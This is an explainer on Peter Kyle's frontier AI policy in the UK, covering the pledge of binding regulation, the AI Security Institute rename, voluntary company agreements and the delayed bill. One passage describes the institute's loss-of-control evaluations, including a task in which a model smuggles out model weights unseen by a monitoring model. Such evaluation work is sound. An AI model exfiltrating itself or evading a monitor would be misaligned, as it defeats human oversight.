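# Peter Kyle and the UK's frontier AI law: from a promised statutory code to growth and security

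## The case for a legal duty: what Kyle promised in opposition

Peter Kyle is a British Labour politician who has represented Hove since 2015. He became his party's spokesman on science and technology in September 2023 and ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from July 2024 to September 2025. In opposition he promised a law requiring companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to give the government the results of their safety tests. No such bill appeared while he was Science Secretary. He spent much of that time promoting investment in AI, and in February 2025 he renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which he said would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025). *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion* (Young, 2026) reports that a new prime minister,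 Andy Burnham, dismissed him in July 2026, after he had moved to the business department.

People still argue over whether Kyle abandoned a safety commitment or found another way of keeping it. The answer depends largely on what he had committed to, and he worded the commitment differently almost every time.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

The promise began as a reply to Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, who hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten governments, the European Union and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) endorsed a plan for testing new models. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but did not join the testing plan.

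The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the agreement's loose terms. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models against risks to national security, safety and society. Developers accepted a responsibility to carry out safety testing "through evaluations, transparency, and other appropriate measures". Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also examined the models before and after release. The terms set no deadline for companies, did not list what material they had to hand over, and included no consequences for failing to cooperate. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak nevertheless spoke of a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), UKTN's report that day,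 could not confirm whether the deal was binding. It was voluntary, and Kyle later called it the "voluntary code", a name that makes it sound more like a set of rules than it was.

Sunak gave the government's share of the testing to a new body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of an existing government taskforce. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models in June 2023, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), and the institute hoped to inherit that access. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute was "not a regulator", would share information with companies voluntarily, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its evaluations did not pass or fail models. The institute could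 ask for a model, examine what it received and report its findings to the developer or other governments, but it could not demand a model, delay a launch or order a repair. If testers found a danger in a company's model, a government spokesperson told the Financial Times in February 2024, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching", as relayed by China Daily.

Sunak had explained why he wanted no law yet in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the summit. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, people could lose control of it altogether. He also said that the state should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". But he favoured innovation by default, and he asked how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".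 He wanted to build expertise inside government first, starting with £100 million for the taskforce.

In 2023, Kyle and Sunak differed more over when to legislate than over whether to. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) records that Sunak conceded at the summit that binding rules would probably be necessary eventually. The case for waiting also had some support outside his party. Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) pointed out that the EU was about to implement the first law of its kind, and that Britain might do well to watch how it went. Sunak's position later hardened. In late 2025, out of office, he told Olson in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (2025) that "The right thing to do here is not to regulate", arguing that companies were cooperating well with the testers in London.

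### The promise, version by version

Kyle gave the first version of his promise on 2 November 2023, as the summit closed. He said in Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation" for the small group of companies at the frontier, because their models could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons. Companies would have to report before training a model above a certain level of capability, run safety tests under independent oversight, and keep their information secure.

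Kyle made the best-known version of the promise on 4 February 2024, when he told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg, "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code". He meant that an Act of Parliament would make the same kind of commitments binding. Companies would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* listed this duty alongside the November ones on reporting and oversight, and said the package went "significantly further" than Bletchley. Kyle was speaking for his party, and within a week his frontbench colleague Chi Onwurah repeated the pledge of urgent, binding regulation, as quoted in *Labour frontbencher advocates for open source software and regulatory innovation* (Thant, 2024).

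On 21 February he took the point to the House of Commons. He said the government had accepted in its own white paper that every jurisdiction would need mandatory reporting on frontier AI. The United States and the EU had "already done it", he said, and he asked why the Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan, was waiting for Labour to keep the country safe. Donelan replied that she would take no lectures and that Britain had the first institute in the world doing pre-release testing (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). Kyle's claim about the United States and the EU was slightly premature, because the American reporting rule rested on a presidential order, which a later president could withdraw, and the EU's AI Act still awaited its final votes.

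On 12 June 2024, three weeks before the general election, Kyle described the plan in softer terms to investors and technology executives at London Tech Week. He said Labour would require frontier companies to release their safety data, but "We don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code". Labour would also keep the institute and "put it on a statutory footing", which means fixing its existence and remit in an Act instead of leaving them to ministers. Davies reported the speech at length in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*. The Labour Party's manifesto, *Change* (2024), followed a day later and covered the whole commitment in part of one sentence, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

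Put together, these statements give four duties:

- A developer planning to train a model above a set level of capability would tell the government so before training began.
- The same developers would run safety tests, and an independent body would oversee them. Kyle did not name the body or say whether the tests had to come before release.
- Frontier developers would give the government their safety test data, that is, the full results with an account of what they had tested for. Kyle expected the institute to use the material. He set no date for handing it over.
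- Frontier developers would keep strong information security. Kyle did not say who would check this, or when.

Kyle's London Tech Week speech, as Davies reported it, retained only the duty on test data, and the manifesto lists no duties at all. These omissions may not mean much, since conference speeches and manifestos are poor places for regulatory detail. Still, the pledge had gained political weight while losing content, and by July 2024 its wording required very little of a minister who wanted to keep it.

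Kyle's proposal left out several things a working law would need. He gave no figure for the threshold, which is hard to set because nobody can measure what a model can do before training it. A duty to report in advance therefore needs a forecast or a proxy, such as the amount of computing power the developer plans to use, which the American order relied on. He named no penalty for a company that refused. He also did not propose a power to stop a release, and putting the institute on a statutory footing would not have created one. Akin's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that Labour had not confirmed which companies it meant. After the election, Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* still relied on Kyle's February remarks for clues to what the bill might contain.

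### Kyle's reasons for a law

Kyle relied most on the history of social media. He gave the BBC interview at the end of a week in which an American senator had told Mark Zuckerberg that he had "blood on his hands", and after the mother of Brianna Ghey, a murdered teenager, had called for tighter controls on social media for under-16s. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reports him as saying that legislators and regulators had been "behind the curve" on those platforms, and that Labour would not let this happen again with AI. This is a strong argument against Sunak's case for waiting until the technology is understood, because people came to understand social media through the harm it did, and by then the products were everywhere. A duty to disclose test results is also a modest law, since it would require companies to share what they know and leave the decision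 about what to do for later. Disclosure could also give the government some of the understanding it needs to legislate well.

The comparison is stronger on timing than on remedy. According to Computing, Kyle was worried about chatbots and deepfakes damaging vulnerable young people. Cheap, ordinary models that would fall below any frontier threshold can cause that kind of harm, and test results on weapons or hacking would do little to prevent it.

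His second reason was public trust. In remarks carried by LBC in November 2023, he argued that Britain could not have earlier cancer diagnoses and smoother traffic unless government got "on top of the risks". On this view, people will not use what they do not trust, and an assurance from the company selling the product is not worth much. Kyle also criticised Sunak as an "inaction man" prime minister who had told the public that AI might threaten their way of life and then declined to act. The criticism was fair, because Sunak had described dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, and voluntary understandings are a modest response to them.

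Kyle said that with the test data, the institute could "reassure the public that independently, we are scrutinising what is happening" at the cutting edge. His argument built on his opponents' premise. Sunak had said that companies should not mark their own homework, and the UK government had admitted in the institute's founding paper that no outsider could verify the results of companies' own tests. Kyle concluded that the institute was not independent enough if it needed companies' permission to see their test data.

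The limited evidence available before the election mostly supported Kyle's case. In 2024 the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited Politico's reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. AISI's own account was more positive. In May 2024 it said it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The two accounts are broadly consistent with some companies giving some access on terms they chose. But the agreement was only six months old, and few people would have considered that long enough to judge it fairly.

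Kyle saved his argument about new entrants for London Tech Week, where it suited the audience. The Bletchley agreement covered only the ten companies that had endorsed it. Kyle said that under a law, any newcomer would know that "there's a legislative foundation that must be adhered to". This was close to an offer of protection for the established companies, since they would keep doing what they had promised and a late arrival could not undercut them by skipping the tests.

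That reassurance depended on the law adding nothing new, and Kyle said Labour would "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code". This is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley text, in which the companies agreed to cooperate while governments tested their models, but not to hand over all their own test data or give notice before training. Either the June version was narrower than the February one, or Kyle was describing new obligations as old ones to people who might have to meet them. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at Fladgate, had seen the difficulty in February, when he told Computing that the plans seemed "laudable at first blush" but needed a lot more work to avoid discouraging investment.

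### Growth in the same speech

Kyle was already interested in investment, and his London Tech Week speech was mainly about growth. He said Labour would put technology "at the heart of our missions" and use it to restart the economy. He cited a scenario from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, in which widespread adoption of AI raised productivity by £75 billion by the fifth year, and he found it "staggering" that the Conservatives had passed up such a sum. DSIT would push businesses to adopt AI. Decision Marketing's *Labour vows to put tech and AI at the heart of economy* reported that technology companies would find it easier to build data centres, including on the green belt, the protected land around English cities. Kyle complained that government had been "the most significant barrier" when it should have been a partner.

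Labour's manifesto also combined regulation with growth. Its pledge of binding regulation appeared in the chapter on economic growth, a few lines below promises to support the AI sector and remove planning barriers to data centres. The same paragraph proposed a new Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals.

Before the election, Kyle offered growth together with a legal duty, and he saw no conflict between them. Critics who date his enthusiasm for growth to 2025 are therefore wrong. The new government took the same line in 2024, when it told the UK Parliament that it intended to legislate and that its proposals would support growth "by ending regulatory uncertainty".

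## The case for growth and security: what Kyle did and argued in office

Within days of the July 2024 election, Kyle commissioned Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI. Clifford, a technology investor, had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit and knew the safety debate well, but Kyle asked him to write about AI's opportunities. The UK government published Clifford's 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), with a foreword by Kyle.

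### Clifford's plan

Clifford described investment in AI as an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still gain from better infrastructure and wider use of existing tools. If progress continued, a country with no stake in advanced AI would have to live with decisions that others took. He therefore judged the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing to be much greater than the risks of doing too much, and he wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". His main proposals were:

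- **Computing power.** The government should expand the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and small firms, at least 20-fold by 2030.
- **Data centres.** It should create AI Growth Zones, where developers would get faster planning approval and easier access to electricity.
- **Data and skills.** It should open at least five valuable public datasets to AI researchers, and Britain should train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030.
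- **Public services.** Departments should look for promising uses of AI, try them quickly on a small scale and spread the ones that worked.
- **National champions.** A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, should invest in companies and form partnerships with them, so that Britain had a share in frontier AI and some influence over it.

Some of the figures are less impressive than they look. Clifford assumed that the need for computing power would keep quadrupling every year, and at that rate a 20-fold expansion covers little more than two years of growth. He conceded that Britain would have to "run to stand still". His estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 came from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in the UK.

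Clifford was more balanced on regulation than the plan's title suggests. He called Britain's light approach a strength, but also argued that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. He wanted ministers to keep funding the institute and thought it "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". He added that any such regulation should preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built up. This condition could count against a strict law, because the institute's access to models depended on the companies' goodwill. He also floated a different kind of law, under which a central body might issue pilot licences that let AI products bypass existing regulators' rules if those regulators proved too cautious.

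In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published the same day, ministers agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations. They partly accepted two, on a licensed dataset of British media and on visas for graduates of leading AI universities. On copyright, they pointed to a consultation already under way. They chose Culham in Oxfordshire for the first Growth Zone, with a data centre that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500. They also repeated the promise to consult on a frontier AI bill and to put the institute on a statutory footing.

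The law firm Wiggin, in *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, called this a wholehearted endorsement. The endorsement was warm, but "agree" often committed DSIT to very little. For example, the department answered the recommendation to "procure smartly" by saying that it would do so, and in many other answers it promised only to explore or scope options. The trade publication eWeek complained that the plan put innovation first and scarcely mentioned safety. That is roughly right about the proportions, although Clifford gave safety and regulation their own section. Kyle mentioned AI safety once in his foreword, as a field in which Britain already led, and did not mention a law.

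### The Paris declaration

Four weeks later France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that Sunak had begun. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement. They pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, wider access to it, and attention to its effect on the environment. The statement listed aims but placed no duty on companies to test models or share results, so Britain did not lose any safety rules by refusing to sign.

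A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text, but said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated this explanation almost word for word to a fellow peer in July. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

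The United States also declined, without giving reasons. Its vice president, JD Vance, had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that governments should put growth ahead of safety. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had stayed out "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because it found the statement too weak and the United States because it was hostile to regulation in general.

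Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration, but it convinced few of its critics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement for the government to disagree with. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, thought the refusal risked the reputation Britain had earned at Bletchley. Tim Flagg, who ran the trade body UKAI, was one of the decision's few named supporters. He welcomed it cautiously, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners, a reason close to the motive Downing Street had denied.

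The official explanation was vague, but it did fit what Kyle did next.

### The argument at Munich

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Kyle explained his policy at a gathering of defence and foreign ministers. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he first argued that AI could end a decade of slow growth and stagnant productivity, create jobs and make the state smaller and more efficient. But "businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them", he said, and he described threats to that trust. Hackers working for foreign states were using AI to write malicious code, criminals had used a live deepfake on a video call to steal $25 million, and the institute had found that it could get around the safeguards of every model it had tested. He concluded that the faster government made the country safe, the faster people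 would take up AI and grow richer from it.

Kyle had also based his case on public trust in opposition, but then he concluded that companies should be legally required to disclose test data. At Munich he concluded that government scientists should study the risks in partnership with the companies. The only new law he mentioned would ban AI tools made to produce images of child sexual abuse.

Security research could plausibly support growth by helping to prevent a serious attack carried out with AI, which could turn the public against the technology as well as harm its victims. The link between security and growth is weaker as an explanation of why firms adopt AI. A company deciding whether to buy a chatbot mostly wants to know whether it gives accurate answers and keeps data private, and it can't learn that from tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Kyle also said of the testing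 he had ordered, "we can't discuss these results publicly", though Britain would share them with allies. There are good reasons to keep such findings secret, but businesses, like the public he had once hoped to reassure, cannot draw much confidence from results they never see.

He then assured the companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and "not a blocker to innovation". This was consistent with his statutory code, which would not have blocked a release either, but he left out the code's duty to disclose.

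That omission is harder to defend given the risks Kyle described in the same speech. He warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", and proposed to prevent it through research and cooperation. If the institute found signs of such a danger in a new model, the developer would still decide what to do about it.

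### What the new name changed

Kyle used the speech to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, issued that day, sets out the practical changes. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and making child abuse images. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download.

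Under its new name, the institute went on studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and it still relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Kyle said in the press release that its work "won't change". Ten days later he told MPs and peers that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

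Those assurances are hard to reconcile with the decision to exclude subjects. When Sunak founded the institute, he said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Birtwistle told the paper he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He was applying Kyle's own argument about trust to the harms people are most likely to encounter. Dudfield called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

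Kyle answered the point about bias in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who by then chaired the Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system does what its maker claims (Kyle, 2025). This is a reasonable division of labour, provided the other teams have comparable expertise and access to the models. He gave Onwurah no figures for their staff or budgets.

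Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried about the closer ties with defence. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that the AI Security Institute would examine the dangers of using frontier models in military systems, which can leak sensitive data or be vulnerable to cyberattack. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear those systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept separate from partnerships with industry, and Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

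The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, supported Kyle, saying in the press release that "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, agreed that the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons, but said the rebranding "achieves little". It would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that promoted good ways of using AI. Brad Carson, president of the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, that "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on".

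Others thought the name was meant for an American audience. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on an international law blog, treated Paris and the renaming together as a turn away from safety and towards Washington's new priorities. The timing supports this reading, and so does the disclaimer about free speech. Sunak had not listed free speech among the institute's subjects, but Vance had complained in Paris that week about AI becoming a tool for "authoritarian censorship". But Britain acted four months before the United States renamed its own safety institute, and Kyle's warnings about loss of control would not have pleased Vance. There is no direct evidence of Kyle's motive, but he may well have chosen a word that Washington would accept for work he meant to continue.

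### What the institute went on to study

The AI Security Institute's later work is a better test of these fears than the announcements. In May 2025 it published *Our Research Agenda* (summarised in techUK, 2025), which lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science with both peaceful and harmful uses, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence, which covers AI that manipulates or deceives people. The agenda shows that Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* was wrong to report in February that the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats.

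Loss of control was a large part of the programme. Researchers had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help. In one, a model doing a legitimate job had to smuggle out the files that make up an AI system without another model noticing. A separate team worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The AI Security Institute team wrote in a post about its plans that no known technical safeguard would remain reliable once AI passed human-level general ability.

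In July, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million backed by Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon, Anthropic and others. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing time. Kyle said alignment had been "at the heart" of the AI Security Institute's work since its first day. The institute later named the first 60 recipients and put total funding at £27 million. This is little compared with what the companies spend on building models, but the government would have had no reason to start the fund if it had lost interest in the extreme risks.

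The AI Security Institute also kept social harms on its agenda, though in a narrower form. In *Navigating the uncharted*, its societal resilience team named four priorities for research and grants: overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The team also wanted to monitor AI's effects on jobs and on the information people receive. In 2026 the institute still listed societal resilience and human influence among its research areas.

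Hogarth and ITIF were therefore more accurate about the institute's main work than those who expected it to abandon safety. Birtwistle's more specific complaint is better supported, because neither the six risk areas nor the four priorities include discrimination by AI systems, the harm behind the scandals he had cited.

### Agreements with the companies

Kyle had also begun making agreements with individual AI developers. He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first on 13 February 2025, the day before the Munich speech. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides said they would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. Anthropic would continue its research with the institute on the abilities and security risks of its models. They also hoped to collaborate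 on science, start-ups and secure supply chains, and to draw on Anthropic's data about how people use AI at work. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and leaves future purchasing decisions open. DSIT later selected Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the government's website, starting with help for jobseekers.

The Google agreement, which Kyle announced on 9 July, was about public services. According to the UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*, Google Cloud would help public bodies replace outdated computer systems and aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Google DeepMind would advise government engineers on using new technology. The announcement did not mention safety testing. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle’s speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, defended the deal as a matter of bargaining power.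 He said public bodies spent £21 billion a year on technology, and hundreds of them were negotiating alone with much larger suppliers. He also answered the charge that he was "too close to big tech".

When the technology news site The Stack pressed the government on what it had agreed, a spokesperson replied that the partnership contained no "specific commercial agreement" and that any later contract would have to follow procurement law. The training was voluntary for civil servants, and Google planned to provide it through an online platform that was already free. The spokesperson acknowledged, however, that the partnership gave Google "a visible position in the public sector market". Google had won only £1 million of work under one major government cloud scheme, against £365 million for Amazon. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, signed a separate memorandum with Google DeepMind in December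 2025, which the UK government (2025) also described as voluntary and not legally binding.

Kyle and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the last of Kyle's three agreements, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 21 July as a partnership for "AI-driven growth". Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and DSIT would look for ways to use advanced models in government and business. OpenAI would also help identify ways to deliver the infrastructure in Clifford's plan, possibly by taking part in Growth Zones. The memorandum specifies no sum of money or site, and includes the same statement that nothing in it is legally binding.

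The OpenAI agreement also has a section on exchanging technical information, which came closer to the disclosure duty Kyle had promised in February 2024 than anything in the other two agreements. OpenAI agreed that its work with the institute "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information about what its models could do and the risks they posed, but the company remained free to decide what to share and when.

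## Why the bill did not appear: stated reasons, reported reasons and reactions

Ministers kept promising a binding law from July 2024 until Kyle left DSIT in September 2025, while he was signing voluntary agreements with AI companies. The expected date for the law kept moving back.

### From the King's Speech to Kyle's departure

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, ministers promised to "establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. But their list of bills did not include one on AI, as Linklaters' *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety* pointed out. Taylor Wessing's *New UK government, new AI legislation* (2024) found no further detail in the background notes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance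 of AI, concludes that Labour did not fully commit to a bill in that first session of Parliament.

Kyle gave more detail on 26 July, in the written statement that announced Clifford's review. The UK government would make the institute a statutory body and regulate only the few developers of the most powerful models, with "a focus on the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". People and businesses that merely used AI would face no new rules. Kyle called these proposals "highly targeted" and promised to consult on them "shortly", but he had not opened the consultation when he left DSIT more than a year later.

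On 6 November, the day after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreement was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make it legally binding. According to the newspaper's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he promised legislation within a year, but also a bill "in the current parliament", which could last until 2029. Tech Monitor understood him to mean the current session, which would normally end much sooner.

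Kyle made his fullest case for the bill on 3 December, before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to the transcript in the committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), he said nobody could "go on TV and justify" leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies. He also wanted the institute at arm's length from government, so that no minister, "including me", could interfere with it. He told any companies that "might be listening" that he was "merely putting" the existing code on a statutory footing.

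In its January 2025 response to Clifford's plan, the UK government gave spring 2025 as the delivery date for the item that included the consultation and the statutory institute. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, sounded less hurried when he wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate", as Ritchie and colleagues record. On 3 February ministers again promised binding requirements, in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that carries parliamentary records.

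Three weeks later, on 24 February, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers had delayed the bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin's note on the story, *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), said the bill was now unlikely to reach Parliament before the summer, if at all. By June the government instead planned a wider bill that would also cover copyright and would not come before the next parliamentary session. When an MP asked for a date on 25 June, Chris Bryant, one of Kyle's junior ministers, said the government would introduce proposals "as soon as we have" them, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

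Starmer moved Kyle to the business department that September. An article in PoliticsHome, *The stakes are too high*, urged Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, to "finally follow through on the promised AI Bill".

### The reasons ministers gave

The usual explanation was that the work was unfinished. On 10 February 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government was still refining its proposals and wanted a "future-proofed" approach to a fast-moving technology, as Parallel Parliament records.

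Vallance was blunter the next day, when Jon Pearce, a Labour MP on the Commons science committee, asked him whether Trump's repeal of Biden's order on AI had affected the drafting of the British bill. "There is no Bill at the moment", Vallance replied, only discussions about what one might look like and a consultation to come. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025) records the exchange. Moments earlier, Vallance had told Pearce that ministers were committed to bringing the bill forward, so he was not announcing that the government was dropping it, though people later quoted him as if he were. But he had admitted that no bill existed seven months after the King's Speech, and he had not answered the question about Trump.

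He gave the committee two reasons for caution. He said that regulating a fast-moving technology too heavily would kill it, though missing the risks would also be a problem. He also thought it "pretty pointless" for one country to have entirely bespoke rules for a global industry. The second reason is a fair objection to an ambitious British regime, but a weaker one to the bill Kyle had described in December, which would have written into law what the companies had already agreed with several governments.

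In April, Vallance seemed to narrow the bill further. He told lawmakers that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most kinds of work, and on superintelligence beyond that. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that ministers were holding the bill back for more advanced systems than people had expected. Kyle's phrase "the AI systems of tomorrow", from July 2024, was consistent with this reading. In opposition, however, Kyle had wanted test data from companies that were already building frontier models. A law aimed only at future systems is also easy to put off. By June, Vallance was stressing in a written answer that "AI is not unregulated in the UK" (text in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He cited existing laws on data protection, competition and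 equality, but those laws do not require developers to show the government their safety tests.

Kyle said less than Vallance about the delay to the safety bill. He gave his longest explanation in a Commons debate on copyright on 22 May 2025, when a Labour MP asked when the promised AI bill would arrive. Kyle said he had already "stretched the boundaries" of what he could reveal, because the legislative programme was in the hands of the King and the Leader of the House, the minister who manages government business. He spoke of "speed and alacrity" but gave no date, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). He did not explain in his reply why the government had found no room for a bill it had promised repeatedly since July 2024.

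### The reasons unnamed sources gave

Unnamed Labour sources gave a different explanation in the Guardian's February report, saying ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* linked the delay to a wider effort to avoid American tariffs and called the refusal to sign the Paris declaration "something of a volte face" for a party that had planned to regulate.

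Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, said in March that she had understood the bill to be coming soon and now worried that it was not. Her committee had asked Vallance whether its absence was a response to JD Vance and Elon Musk's attacks on European regulation. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) quotes her concerns and DSIT's reply to The Guardian. The department said it still intended to legislate and was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment", with a consultation "in due course". It did not say whether American opinion had contributed to the delay.

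Onwurah was a credible critic because she had made the same pledge from the opposition front bench and had worked with Kyle on Labour's technology policy. Her suspicion fits the timing of the February report, which came soon after Trump took office and Vance attacked regulation in Paris. But Trump's return does not explain the whole delay. Ministers had left AI off the list of bills in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and had not opened the consultation they had promised "shortly" by the time of the American election. Kyle then repeated the pledge the day after Trump won. The new administration probably gave ministers a stronger reason to postpone a bill that was already late.

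The fear of losing investment is easier to document, and Kyle came close to expressing it himself. In remarks from 2024 quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, he said he was probably the first Science Secretary to deal with companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation. He called for "a bit of sense of humility" and for the kind of statecraft Britain had previously reserved for other countries. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have held back because it feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. They also say it lacked alternatives, because Labour had promised not to raise taxes on working people, its own fiscal rules limited borrowing, and earlier governments had already made the easier savings in public services. AI seemed to offer growth and cheaper services without tax rises, more borrowing or further cuts.

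It is unclear whether the bill would have driven companies away. Britain is a small market, and Ritchie and colleagues accept that developers might leave it if the government imposed requirements they did not already meet. But Kyle had told MPs in December that he would impose no such requirements. If he was right, the companies had little reason to leave. A government could still worry that Washington would object to any AI law, however mild. That is a diplomatic concern, though, and ministers never publicly defended the delay on those grounds.

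### How copyright became part of the bill

The bill was first connected with copyright at Labour's conference in September 2024, when Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, said she was bringing forward legislation to clarify when companies could train AI on copyrighted work. She soon corrected herself and said the government was holding talks between AI companies and creative businesses, as Taylor Wessing reported. At the end of the year ministers opened a consultation on the question and indicated that they preferred letting companies train on a work unless its owner opted out. Many artists and publishers saw this as permission to take their work.

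The House of Lords then pressed the government on AI and copyright by repeatedly adding amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill on public services and data sharing. The version that reached MPs on 22 May would have let ministers require developers to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which works they had used and how they had obtained them. The Commons had already rejected a similar amendment twice.

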